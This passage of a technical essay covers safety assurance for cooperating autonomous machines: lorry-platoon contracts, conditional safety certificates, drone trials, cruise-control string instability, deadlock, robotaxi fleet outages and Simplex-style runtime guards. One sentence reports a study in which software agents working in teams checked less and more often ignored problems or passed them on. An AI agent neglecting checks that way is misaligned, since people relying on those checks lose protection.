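The contract and the radio link together save 38 metres, which reduces the gap to 18 metres. ENSEMBLE's paper specification for driverless followers set a gap of 7 metres at 80 km/h, but the formula gives 15 metres at that speed. For the lorries to drive 7 metres apart, the leader would have to limit its braking to what the follower can match, even with an obstacle ahead. The leader's guarantee would then depend on which lorry was behind it, so the lorries would have to negotiate.

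Contracts also reduce the number of tests needed. With fifty types of lorry, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, ordered convoys of four. Testing them all at one an hour, day and night, would take about 700 years. With contracts, the makers assess the fifty types, and software compares guarantees with assumptions when lorries meet. These checks cover what the contracts describe, but a long convoy can also behave in ways that no pair of neighbouring lorries does, which is a problem of coordination.

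### Conditional safety certificates

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, contains several guarantees, each with conditions that software can check in the field, whereas an ordinary certificate applies to a fixed product. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using a tractor that pulls a round baler. The baler's computer controls the tractor's speed and steering as it collects the cut grass. When the paper was first published in 2015, such products worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analysed together.

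For each guarantee, safety experts write a logical formula with two kinds of input. Demands are properties that other machines must guarantee, and runtime evidence is anything else the machine must check while operating, such as its location or the state of a sensor. An independent body can examine the whole argument before sale, with only these inputs still to be determined. When the machines connect, the evaluation starts with those that depend on no others and works up to the application that needs them all.

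In the example, a tractor coupled to a baler could kill a bystander if it started moving by itself. The required safety level is stricter near houses, where people are more likely to be present, than in remote fields. The baler's ConSert therefore has one guarantee that permits full automation everywhere, another that permits it only in certain areas, and a default that permits very little. Someone must also be responsible for the combined system, and the manufacturers have agreed that this is the maker of the application, here the baler's manufacturer.

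Reich and colleagues wrote ConSerts for a platoon of two lorries. The follower carries the responsibility, because if the radio fails only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state. Its certificate amounts to:

- High quality: the radio delay is under 300 milliseconds, the follower's own speed measurement is healthy, and the leader's broadcast speed is at most 2 km/h too high.
- Medium quality: the same, except that the leader's speed may be up to 4 km/h too high.
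- Otherwise: no safe platooning.

The leader measures its speed from its wheels and also calculates it from the engine speed. If the wheel measurement fails, the leader withdraws the 2 km/h guarantee and offers the 4 km/h one. The follower's software re-evaluates its formulas and drops from high to medium quality. In the convoy above, the leader would stop 2.3 metres sooner than expected with an error of 2 km/h, and 4.5 metres sooner with an error of 4 km/h. The required gap therefore grows from 20.2 to 22.4 metres, and the convoy continues.

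A radio failure is more serious, because it leaves the follower with no guarantees and the follower must drop back towards 35 metres. If it is 18 metres behind when the link fails and immediately slows at 1 metre per second squared while the leader holds its speed, the gap takes about two and a half seconds to become long enough for the follower's reduced speed. An emergency stop within that time could cause a collision, even though every formula gave the correct result. The follower could keep a few metres in reserve or brake harder when the link fails. Either way, the contract has to cover the transition as well as the states before and after it.

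### Digital Dependability Identities and their trials

A ConSert contains only the conditions that matter in the field. The hazard analyses, models of how faults spread, safety argument and evidence behind it belong to a larger file, the Digital Dependability Identity, which Schneider and colleagues describe as a living assurance case. Engineers create this file during design and maintain it for as long as the product is in service. A common data format allows companies with different tools to combine their files. Makers can leave out details that would reveal their designs, which matters for lorries from competing manufacturers.

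The EU project DEIS developed the idea, and CORDIS lists evaluation in four use cases among the project's aims. The platooning example by Reich and colleagues comes from this project. They started from the hazard of too short a gap, traced its possible causes, decided which to cover with a worst-case assumption and which with measurement, and derived the two certificates. The example shows that engineers can get from a conventional hazard analysis to formulas that a lorry could evaluate. It is a worked design that was not tested on the road, so it does not show how often those formulas would be wrong in traffic.

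A later EU project, SESAME, put ConSerts on real drones. *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes work with three drones of the same model, in simulation and in the field. Each drone's certificate combined the estimated reliability of its battery, motors and radio with the accuracy of its navigation. This determined whether the drone could take on extra work, carry on, hold its position, return or land at once. A certificate for the whole mission then determined whether the remaining drones could take over a lost drone's share.

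In one of the project's three reported scenarios, overheating cut a drone's battery charge from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. The drone returned for a battery change without the new software, but with it finished the mission at about 510 seconds, and availability was 91% instead of 80%. However, this result measures usefulness, and the rule allowed the drone to keep flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9. That threshold may be sensible over an empty disaster area when lives depend on the search, but a drone flying above a crowd would need a very different one.

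In another scenario, the software judged a drone's person detection too uncertain at high altitude and sent the drone lower, where the detector was 99.8% accurate. Nikolaou and colleagues don't report its accuracy at the higher altitude. In the last scenario, an attacker fed a drone false data. The software detected the attack, and another drone's camera helped the affected drone land precisely without GPS. This is impressive, but a single attack doesn't show how many others the software would miss.

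The trials therefore show that ConSerts can run on working machines and change their behaviour. They are weaker evidence about self-integration, because one project chose the drones, wrote the certificates and ran the mission, and no drone had to work with an unfamiliar machine.

Learned components are also difficult to fit into a ConSert. A ConSert is a logical formula, so its inputs are true or false, whereas a detector's reliability is a matter of degree. The drones' software used a threshold to turn an uncertainty estimate into a yes or no. Schneider and colleagues list uncertainty among the unresolved issues, and Reich and colleagues planned to add probabilities. Until someone does this convincingly, certificates will make guarantees about perception look more certain than they are.

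### Theorem proving when machines meet

Rushby wants machines to exchange their vocabularies, contracts and safety arguments, and then run a theorem prover on them. He has in mind SMT solvers, programs that determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check the contracts, the solver searches for a case in which every guarantee holds but an assumption fails. If it proves that no such case exists, the contracts are compatible.

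When they do not fit, a related method can look for a repair. An engineer supplies a template with blanks, and the solver fills them in. For the convoy, the template might be a gap of A seconds at every speed up to 25 metres per second. With radio, the formula above simplifies to 0.3v + v²/60, so the problem is

find A such that, for every v from 0 to 25, A × v ≥ 0.3v + v²/60

The solver alternates between guessing and checking:

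1. It tries A = 0.5.
2. It looks for a speed at which this fails and finds 25, where the follower needs 17.9 metres and would have 12.5.
3. It uses this counterexample to choose a larger value, say 0.72.
4. It finds no speed at which 0.72 fails, which proves that this gap is sufficient.

The same procedure can produce a monitor or a small controller if the template includes a suitable one. Rushby expects the missing pieces between machines to be short programs that such methods can easily produce.

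Hazard analysis is harder because the solver needs a model of the surroundings to search. Rushby sketches a shared one in which a source of energy together with a large flow of oxygen leads to fire. If the laser's model lists the laser as a source of energy and the anaesthesia machine's model lists extra oxygen, a search finds the danger before the operation begins. He suggests starting with medical devices and having manufacturers, regulators and the public maintain the shared model together, adding the cause of each accident after it happens.

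This requires expertise of the people who build the model instead of those who analyse each combination, which is a real gain when there are millions of combinations. But the search can only find dangers that follow from what somebody has entered, so it would not protect the first person harmed by a hazard that nobody had listed.

### Shipping contracts and signed evidence

Rueß also applies contracts to commerce, including the supply chain for made-to-order trainers. A ship offers to carry "A from B to C in exchange for D", and a customer accepts or makes a counter-offer. If the harbour is off the ship's route, the ship might call there for a small extra fee. If the ship gets stuck in a channel, the federation cancels that contract, goes back to an earlier choice and looks for another carrier.

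To make the actors honour their contracts, Rueß proposes a higher authority that collects evidence of a breach and punishes it. This suits an order of trainers better than a convoy of lorries, because a refund can make up for a late delivery, but if a leading lorry breaks its braking guarantee, the crash happens before any authority can act. Penalties might still deter a manufacturer from publishing a guarantee it has not checked. Rueß leaves open how such contracts would fit into existing legal systems and who could verify them.

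Any such authority needs evidence of who stated what. Rueß and the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had been developing a logic for this purpose, Cyberlogic, since the early 2000s. Ruess and Shankar (2023), in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, write K ▷ φ for "K attests to φ". K signs the statement φ with a private key that only K holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The logic does not allow anyone to conclude φ from K ▷ φ alone. That step needs a further premise, that K has authority over statements of this kind:

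(K ▷ φ) ⇒ φ

Authority can pass along a chain. For a convoy, an approval body might authorise a manufacturer to certify the brakes of its own lorries. The manufacturer signs a statement that a certain model never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, and the leading lorry signs a statement that it is that model and that its brakes are healthy. The follower's software combines the signed statements into a proof that the leader satisfies the follower's assumption. Such a proof is usually quick to check, even if it is hard to find.

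Signed statements can also go out of date. Cyberlogic timestamps them with a trusted clock, and an authority can make its delegation revocable. In that case, the follower accepts the manufacturer's statement only if it also has one from the approval body confirming that the body had not withdrawn the manufacturer's authority up to a given time. A lorry without a recent connection may not have that second statement.

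Checking a proof normally requires access to the policies of everyone involved, which companies are unlikely to publish. Ruess and Shankar propose a form of encryption that would let a follower check the result without seeing the policies.

### False certificates

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. Suppose the leader's certificate gives its maximum braking as 6 metres per second squared, but the true figure is 8. The follower then keeps a gap of 18 metres when it needs 31. In an emergency stop, a follower with the weakest permitted brakes would hit the leader at about 40 km/h. The certificate could be wrong without anyone having lied, for example because a workshop had fitted better brakes.

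A follower can check some guarantees for itself. The ENSEMBLE joining procedure compares the leader's broadcast position with radar, and software could do the same for speed. But the follower can see how hard the leader is able to brake only during an emergency stop, when it is too late to widen the gap.

Another defence is reputation. *Self-improving System Integration* (Bellman, Botev and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on trust communities, in which machines rate one another's conduct and exclude members that misbehave. Researchers have applied the idea to networks of volunteers who share computing power, where members interact often and a bad one mostly wastes time. Lorries could build up a record on matters such as accurate speed reports. But a long record of gentle driving is almost no evidence of how well a lorry will stop in an emergency, so for rare events like this the following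 lorry has to rely on whoever inspected the brakes.

### What the contract leaves out

Even a true guarantee may not cover what its reader needs. The convoy contract guarantees that the leader will not brake harder than 6 metres per second squared. If the leader runs into a broken-down lorry, it may stop almost on the spot without violating that guarantee. A follower 18 metres behind would hit the wreck at about 80 km/h. It would have needed a gap of 70 metres to stop in time.

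The calculation rested on the unstated assumption that a lorry can stop only by braking. A solver would find no conflict between the two contracts, because they agree on every term they contain. An experienced engineer might well have asked about collisions, and could then have tightened the guarantee or openly accepted the remaining risk. Contracts are therefore a good way to reuse a hazard analysis that people have already done, but they do much less to replace one.

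### A stranger joins

Esterle and colleagues describe four green robots that are meant to form a certain shape. Three have connected when an unknown red robot arrives and takes the last place. The shape is now complete, but the green robots may have no record of that, and the fourth green robot may attach and spoil it. An outside observer could confirm the shape, but the group depends on what each robot reports about itself to find out whether the structure will bear a load. This includes the red robot, which may have a different owner and use different terms.

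Under a contract scheme, a robot without an acceptable certificate satisfies no demands, so the green robots would reject the structure and start again elsewhere. This is safe but wasteful, and it assumes they can detach from the red robot.

A vehicle that refuses a contract with another must still share the motorway with it. If a van with no certificate pulls in between two lorries, the following lorry has no guarantee from the van and no radio link to it, so it needs a gap of 56 metres and may have less than ten. It can only slow down and let the gap grow. The lorries behind must then respond, even though their own contracts are still intact.

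## How machines coordinate once they act together

When a van cuts into a convoy, each lorry behind it may slow a little more than the one in front. The last lorry may then almost stop, though nobody designed it to do so.

Coordination means fitting the actions of several machines together so that the group works. It can take several forms:

| Form | How machines decide | Example | Main weakness |
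|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One controller instructs all of them | Software that routes warehouse robots | Everything depends on the controller and its information |
| Negotiated | They exchange offers and agree on a plan | A lorry that asks to join a convoy | It takes time and needs reliable partners |
| Self-organised | Each reacts to its neighbours by its own rules | Cars on cruise control that follow one another | Nobody may have checked the result for the group |

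Most real systems mix these approaches. A robotaxi finds its own way through traffic, but its operator can call the whole fleet back to the depot. In *Interwoven Systems*, Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz consider central control infeasible when the machines belong to different owners, because the controller would need current, detailed knowledge of every member's goals, resources and surroundings, all of which keep changing. A federation therefore has to rely mostly on negotiation and self-organisation.

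### Emergent behaviour

Rueß uses "emergent" in passing, for surprising behaviour that machines may show when they move from a simulation into the real world. Surprise is hard to test for because it depends on the observer. For assurance, it is more useful to define emergent behaviour strictly, as a property of the group that does not appear in any member's specification.

An engineer can test for an emergent property by writing it down with a measurable limit, checking that no member's specification contains it, and measuring it in groups of different sizes. For a convoy, the property might be that a dip in the leader's speed never grows as it passes back to the last lorry. This property is emergent because each lorry's specification covers only its own speed and its gap to the lorry ahead. Emergent behaviour can be useful or dangerous, and a designer may have intended it.

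### Disturbances that grow

A line of vehicles is string stable if small disturbances shrink as they pass from vehicle to vehicle. Suppose the leader briefly slows by 5 km/h and each vehicle slows by 10% more than the one ahead. The tenth follower then slows by

5 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 13 km/h

and the twentieth by 34 km/h. If each vehicle instead slowed by 5% less than the one ahead, the tenth would slow by only 3 km/h.

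Disturbances grow because followers react late. By the time a car has matched the speed of the car ahead, it is too close, so it has to drive more slowly than that car for a while to restore the gap. The next car then has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

Adaptive cruise control, which uses sensors to keep a set gap to the car ahead, is a good test case because millions of drivers use it. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,900 kilometres of driving. They had no access to the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a formula to each car's behaviour:

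acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

T is the time gap, and k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car corrects errors in distance and speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For a car that follows this formula and reacts without delay, it becomes

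k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

For one of the tested models at its shortest following distance, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and T was 0.82 seconds, so the left-hand side is only 0.59. At the longest distance it is 0.74. With the k values from the shortest setting, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, and its actual sensing delay of almost a second makes it less stable still. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

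Gunter and colleagues then put seven cars of that model in a line behind a leader travelling at about 80 km/h. When the leader slowed by 10 km/h, the last car slowed by 40 km/h. This took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. If the growth was even, each car slowed by about 23% more than the one ahead. In a test with two cars, the follower would have slowed by 12 km/h when the leader slowed by 10, a difference few engineers would consider alarming. The simulation with the fitted formula also underestimated the problem, predicting that the last car would slow by 34 km/h.

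Later road tests mostly gave the same result. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues review, seven cars drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. They conclude that commercial systems are still not string stable, because manufacturers prefer a smooth ride to a quick response. Some evidence suggests that longer time gaps help. Radio links between cars help more, because a car can respond before its own sensors register a change. In a test of four cars, the line was stable only with radio links. None of this proves that cruise control is worse than human drivers, who also cause traffic jams for no apparent reason. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

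A single automated car can also make the traffic around it smoother. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a ring road on which 21 cars developed a stop-and-go wave. The wave soon disappeared when one of the cars switched to automatic control, and it returned when the driver took over again. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single controlled car in rush-hour traffic near Nashville roughly halved the variance of speeds up to 600 metres behind it.

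A convoy's gap can therefore be long enough for an emergency stop but too short for string stability. The solver's time gap of 0.72 seconds prevented a collision between two lorries. To be string stable at that gap, a lorry with the test car's k₁ would have to react to speed differences about four times as strongly as the test car, with no delay.

But engineers can write string stability into the contract. If every lorry must pass on a smaller dip in speed than it receives, a dip will shrink as it travels down any convoy of such lorries, whatever their order. This holds for gentle changes of speed, but not once a lorry is braking as hard as it can. With this requirement in each lorry's specification, string stability is no longer emergent by the definition above, because the requirement implies it.

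### Deadlock between cautious machines

Four cars that wait for one another at a four-way stop are in deadlock. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines deadlock in a way that software can detect. The software draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has stopped and B is predicted to cross A's intended path. If the arrows form a closed loop, the cars are in deadlock.

Every car in the loop may be meeting all its safety requirements, since a stationary car rarely causes a collision. The cars fail on liveness, the requirement that a machine eventually makes progress. Engineers who specify only safety may therefore get a group of machines that never moves.

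Cheng and colleagues searched for deadlocks with a program that varied the routes and starting times of simulated cars so that they reached the same place at the same moment. It tested two driving systems, one of which could exchange messages with other cars, and found about 188 deadlocks, compared with about 59 for the best rival method. The results show that a targeted search can find many failures that random testing or tests of one car at a time would miss, but they do not show how often deadlocks would occur in normal traffic.

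Symmetry is a common cause of deadlock. If two robots with the same rule for giving way reach a doorway at the same time from mirror-image positions, the rule gives neither of them priority. Buying robots from different manufacturers would not necessarily prevent this. According to *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), a symmetrical layout can cause deadlock even among robots that react with different strengths.

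One remedy for deadlock is to break the symmetry early. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), robots calculate a measure of how close they are to deadlock and change speed when that measure falls below a threshold. In tests at a doorway and an intersection, the robots always got through and never collided. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) use a table of numbers that sets how much each robot gives way to each of the others. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if the table and the robots' controllers meet certain conditions, and they demonstrate the method in simulation. The robots keep an extra safety margin, partly because their braking is limited.

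Somebody still has to set the rules by which machines in a federation coordinate. A simple rule, such as letting the vehicle with the lowest registration number go first, would settle who goes first at a four-way stop, but only if every maker adopted it and the cars could identify one another.

The nearest case on a real street occurred on 6 December 2025, when two empty Waymo cars made slight contact while turning round in a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reported that a third car, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Residents could not get out. This was not a pure case of circular waiting, because it began with a collision, but the third car helped to block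 the street by stopping, as a cautious machine should.

### Conflicting goals

Machines can also obstruct one another when they need the same resource. Suppose two lorries arrive at the only free charger, one needing an hour and the other ten minutes. If the lorry that needs an hour charges first, the other waits an hour, but if it charges second, it waits only ten minutes. A dispatcher responsible for both would therefore let the shorter charge go first, but two lorries that each try to leave as early as possible would both claim the charger.

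Always serving the shortest request first can be unfair in a different way. If lorries that need ten minutes keep arriving, the one that needs an hour will never charge. Computer scientists call this starvation, and Bellman and colleagues include "never starve anyone" among the policies they suggest for such groups. They also propose that a machine count harm to others against its own success. For example, a lorry's score would fall if its charging left another unable to reach the next charger.

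Bellman and colleagues hope that machines will give way now in return for similar treatment later. That might work among lorries that share a depot every night, but machines in a convoy that lasts forty minutes and never meets again would have little chance to return the favour. Machines would also benefit from exaggerating their urgency, so the group would need evidence for such claims. These proposals have not been tested, and the right policy can change with the situation. They give the example of traffic control, which normally tries to reduce the average wait but may have to switch to clearing as many vehicles as possible when the roads are full.

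The best recent experiment, *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026), used software agents rather than vehicles in four simulated settings with shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This supports the idea that separate loyalties harm the group, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for lorries.

### One cause, many failures

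If 1,000 cars each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in a given hour, and the breakdowns were independent, about one car would break down per hour. A hundred breakdowns in the same hour would practically never happen. Engineers use the term "common cause" for an event that makes many machines fail together. A fleet whose cars share the same software, maps, mobile network and support staff has many potential common causes.

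On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited for a response, adding to the congestion.

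Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. They drove on from over 96% of these, and people had to retrieve them from the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the problem with unlit signals. Still, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a city hearing where officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

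A test of one car at one unlit signal would probably have gone well, because an operator would have answered promptly. The trouble came from the number of simultaneous requests. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help every five hours. That makes 200 requests and 400 minutes of work an hour, so ten operators have time to spare. If all 1,000 cars ask at once, the work comes to 2,000 minutes:

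1,000 × 2 / 10 = 200 minutes

The last car waits more than three hours. With twice the staff, it would still wait 100 minutes. If 95% of the cars could proceed without asking, ten operators could clear the remaining fifty requests in ten minutes.

Waymo chose the latter approach. It can now mark an area as having no power, so its cars are prepared for unlit signals and make fewer requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. Both changes are sensible and use fleet information that a single car lacks, but they address only one cause, which the company has already encountered.

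The calculation assumes that each answer frees a car. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free particular cars first. Answering the second car in a queue doesn't free it while the first is still waiting. He suggests that choosing the right order is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent. Smith also considers a power cut that takes down the mobile network, which would leave the cars needing more help than usual and unable to get any.

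The largest sudden failure of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. More than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Calls to the police began at 8:57 pm, and nobody was injured (Caixin Global, 2026). The police attributed the event to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). That explanation is too vague to show what the cars had in common, or whether another company's fleet could fail in the same way.

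A common cause can affect many machines at once without any fault. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on the 4 July holiday. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in the area on 18 November because of heavy rain and flooding. Deliberately stopping a fleet is much safer than letting it get stuck, but passengers lose their transport either way.

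Shared software also makes repairs easier. Later that week, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed motorway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a software update was enough. Police had directed traffic by hand during the power cut eleven months earlier, so the two weaknesses could easily arise together. A federation of machines from different makers would avoid some of these common causes because its members run different software, but a flood or a mobile network failure could still stop all of them.

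### Assuring swarms and other groups

A swarm is a large group of robots that follow fairly simple rules and react mainly to nearby robots. AERoS, a process that Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2023, takes an existing method for assuring learned components and adapts it to the emergent behaviour of swarms. Engineers define the behaviour they want from the group, derive safety requirements from it, and then model, verify and deploy the swarm, collecting evidence at each stage. The paper illustrates the process with a swarm that runs a public cloakroom. A process like this helps engineers examine the group as well as the individual robots, but the confidence it provides depends on the evidence they can get.

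That evidence still comes mostly from small groups or simulations. The remedies for deadlock worked in doorways, intersections and simulated encounters. Cherenson and Panagou tested their team method on six simulated drones. The motorway experiment near Nashville was much larger, with 100 automated vehicles in real traffic, and *Control of multi-agent systems* calls it the largest of its kind at the time. But it was designed to smooth traffic, not to establish a bound on collisions.

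Results for a small group don't automatically apply to a large one. In the eight-car test, the cruise control switched off only in the last car, so a test with four cars would have missed this. Engineers can look for a requirement on each member that implies the group property, as with string stability, so that the size of the group matters much less. If they cannot find one, they can limit the group to sizes they have tested. A federation's membership also changes, and *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* notes that this makes both safety and liveness harder to certify.

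### Who answers for a joint failure?

When one company runs the whole fleet, the answer is fairly clear. Waymo had to explain the December stoppages to the state regulator and the city, and it could change the software in every car. But outsiders depended on what it chose to disclose. It first claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential, then released it voluntarily. Smith wants companies to say more about what happened and why, and to plan for emergencies with regulators and local officials. He adds that firefighters and other first responders effectively subsidise automated vehicles when they deal with the consequences.

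After the Baidu outage in Wuhan, China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. A regulator who does not know the cause of a failure may be right to stop everyone, but a careful company can then be denied new licences because of another company's failure.

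Failures are harder to attribute in a convoy of lorries from different makers. Suppose that each lorry amplifies a dip in speed by 20% and the eighth runs into the seventh. No part has broken, and every lorry has met its specification. The eighth lorry behaved just like the others, so there is no reason to single out its maker. If the joining contract had required every lorry to reduce such dips, investigators could use the lorries' records to identify which ones had broken it. That requirement would also make the convoy safer.

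Deadlocks and overloaded support services are harder to divide in this way, because the fault may lie in the arrangement itself. Somebody has to be responsible for it. For the tractor and baler, the manufacturers agreed that this would be the maker of the application. In a convoy, it could be whoever runs the joining service, if that operator can set conditions and refuse members.

There is limited evidence from software agents that naming a responsible party also changes behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Appointing one agent as safety lead reliably helped, while group discussion and mutual criticism did not. People who work for lorry makers might have the same habits, though the lorries themselves do not. The convoy as a whole will probably go unchecked if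 each maker assumes that another has checked it.

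## Checking and restraining machines while they run

Some checks on a convoy have to wait until it is on the road, because nobody knows beforehand which lorries will meet. Engineers can check a machine in three ways:

| Method | What it examines | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Situations that somebody has chosen | Mostly before release | Situations that nobody chose |
| Formal verification | Every behaviour of a mathematical model | Before release | Whatever the model leaves out |
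| Runtime verification | The run now taking place | During operation | Faults that this run has not yet exposed |

In model checking, a common type of formal verification, a program searches all the behaviours of a model. If one of them breaks a requirement, the program returns the steps that led to the violation, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains. Testing and runtime verification both compare actual behaviour with expected behaviour, but according to *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), testers create the situations, whereas runtime verification observes events as they occur. Runtime verification therefore covers very little of a system's possible behaviour, but it does cover the actual run, in which somebody could get hurt.

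### From a requirement to a monitor

A runtime monitor checks a running system against a stated property. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) lists three steps for making one: specifying the property, building the monitor, and instrumenting the system so that the monitor receives the data it needs.

Take the follower that loses its radio link at 90 km/h, 18 metres behind the leader, when it now needs 35. Engineers might require that it start slowing down within half a second of the last message. In a temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this could read:

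always: if gap < 35 m and silence ≥ 0.3 s, then within 0.2 s: deceleration ≥ 1 m/s²

Software can translate such a formula into a monitor automatically. This one needs little more than a timer:

1. It waits until the gap is under 35 metres and the link has been silent for 0.3 seconds.
2. It starts the timer.
3. If the lorry's deceleration reaches 1 metre per second squared in time, the monitor returns to step 1.
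4. If 0.2 seconds pass first, it reports a violation.

Engineers must feed the monitor the arrival times of messages, the radar distance and the measured deceleration without slowing down the lorry's other software. Rueß considers this instrumentation the main difficulty of runtime monitoring.

The formula needs a deadline. If it required only that the lorry slow down eventually, no monitor could report a violation, because the lorry might still slow down later. Runtime verification can therefore check fewer properties than model checking can.

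A monitor of this kind reports whether a property holds but does not change what the system does, as *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) points out. By the time it reports a violation, the follower has already spent half a second too close to the leader. Preventing harm requires a guard, which is a monitor that can also override or stop the component it checks. The guard must act before the property fails.

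### The Simplex design

The best-known design for a guard is Simplex, in which a decision module switches between an advanced controller and a safe one. The advanced controller performs better, but only the safe controller has been verified to keep the machine out of danger. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

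A decision module that always chose the safe controller would be sound, but the machine would never benefit from the advanced controller. The hard part is switching late enough to gain that benefit but early enough for the safe controller to work. To be sound, the module may leave the advanced controller in charge only if, whatever that controller does before the next check, the safe controller will still be able to keep the machine safe.

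This makes the safe set smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong. A lorry doing 90 km/h, 30 metres from a stationary queue, has not hit anything. But if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so no controller can prevent a collision.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a framework for programming robots. Every Δ seconds, its decision module computes all the states the machine could reach within 2Δ under any possible commands. If any of those states is outside the safe set, the module switches to the safe controller. The look-ahead is 2Δ because one Δ may pass before the next check and another before the safe controller first runs.

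Suppose the module in the lorry checks every 0.1 seconds, and the lorry can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared at most. In 0.2 seconds it could travel 5.0 metres and reach 25.2 metres per second, from which it would need 63.5 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the clear road ahead falls below 68.5 metres. With one check per second, the same calculation gives 125 metres. (Both figures assume brakes that respond at once.)

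Desai and colleagues prove that the machine never leaves the safe set if it starts out under this rule and the following conditions hold:

- Both controllers run at least once in every Δ.
- The safe controller, starting anywhere in the safe set, keeps the machine inside it indefinitely.
- The advanced controller regains control only in a smaller set of states, from which no commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ.

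They also assume that the software knows the machine's position and speed to within stated bounds. The proof requires the advanced controller only to keep its commands within a known range, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. This is why *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its runtime assurance proposals on Simplex, while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

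In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that the advanced controller can work only inside the region certified for the safe controller, so a cautious certificate leaves much of the machine's capability unused. They gave a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculated the safe region for its current context as it drove. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

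### SOTER's drones

Desai and colleagues used SOTER to build a surveillance drone. They chose an easy setting, with no wind and stationary obstacles whose positions were given to the software in advance. On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the advanced controller alone, but it sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with both.

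The same method protected the battery. The safe controller takes over and lands the drone while there is still enough charge to land from the greatest permitted height, even if the advanced controller drains the battery as fast as possible until the switch.

In a longer simulation, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time.

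The theorem assumes that each controller runs at least once in every Δ. That condition failed in the crashes, so they don't refute the theorem. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would have prevented them. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Between a quarter and a third of the emergencies ended in a crash, depending on whether the 109 takeovers include those that came too late. Proving a guard correct gives little assurance unless the computer it runs on has also been assured.

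### Racing cars

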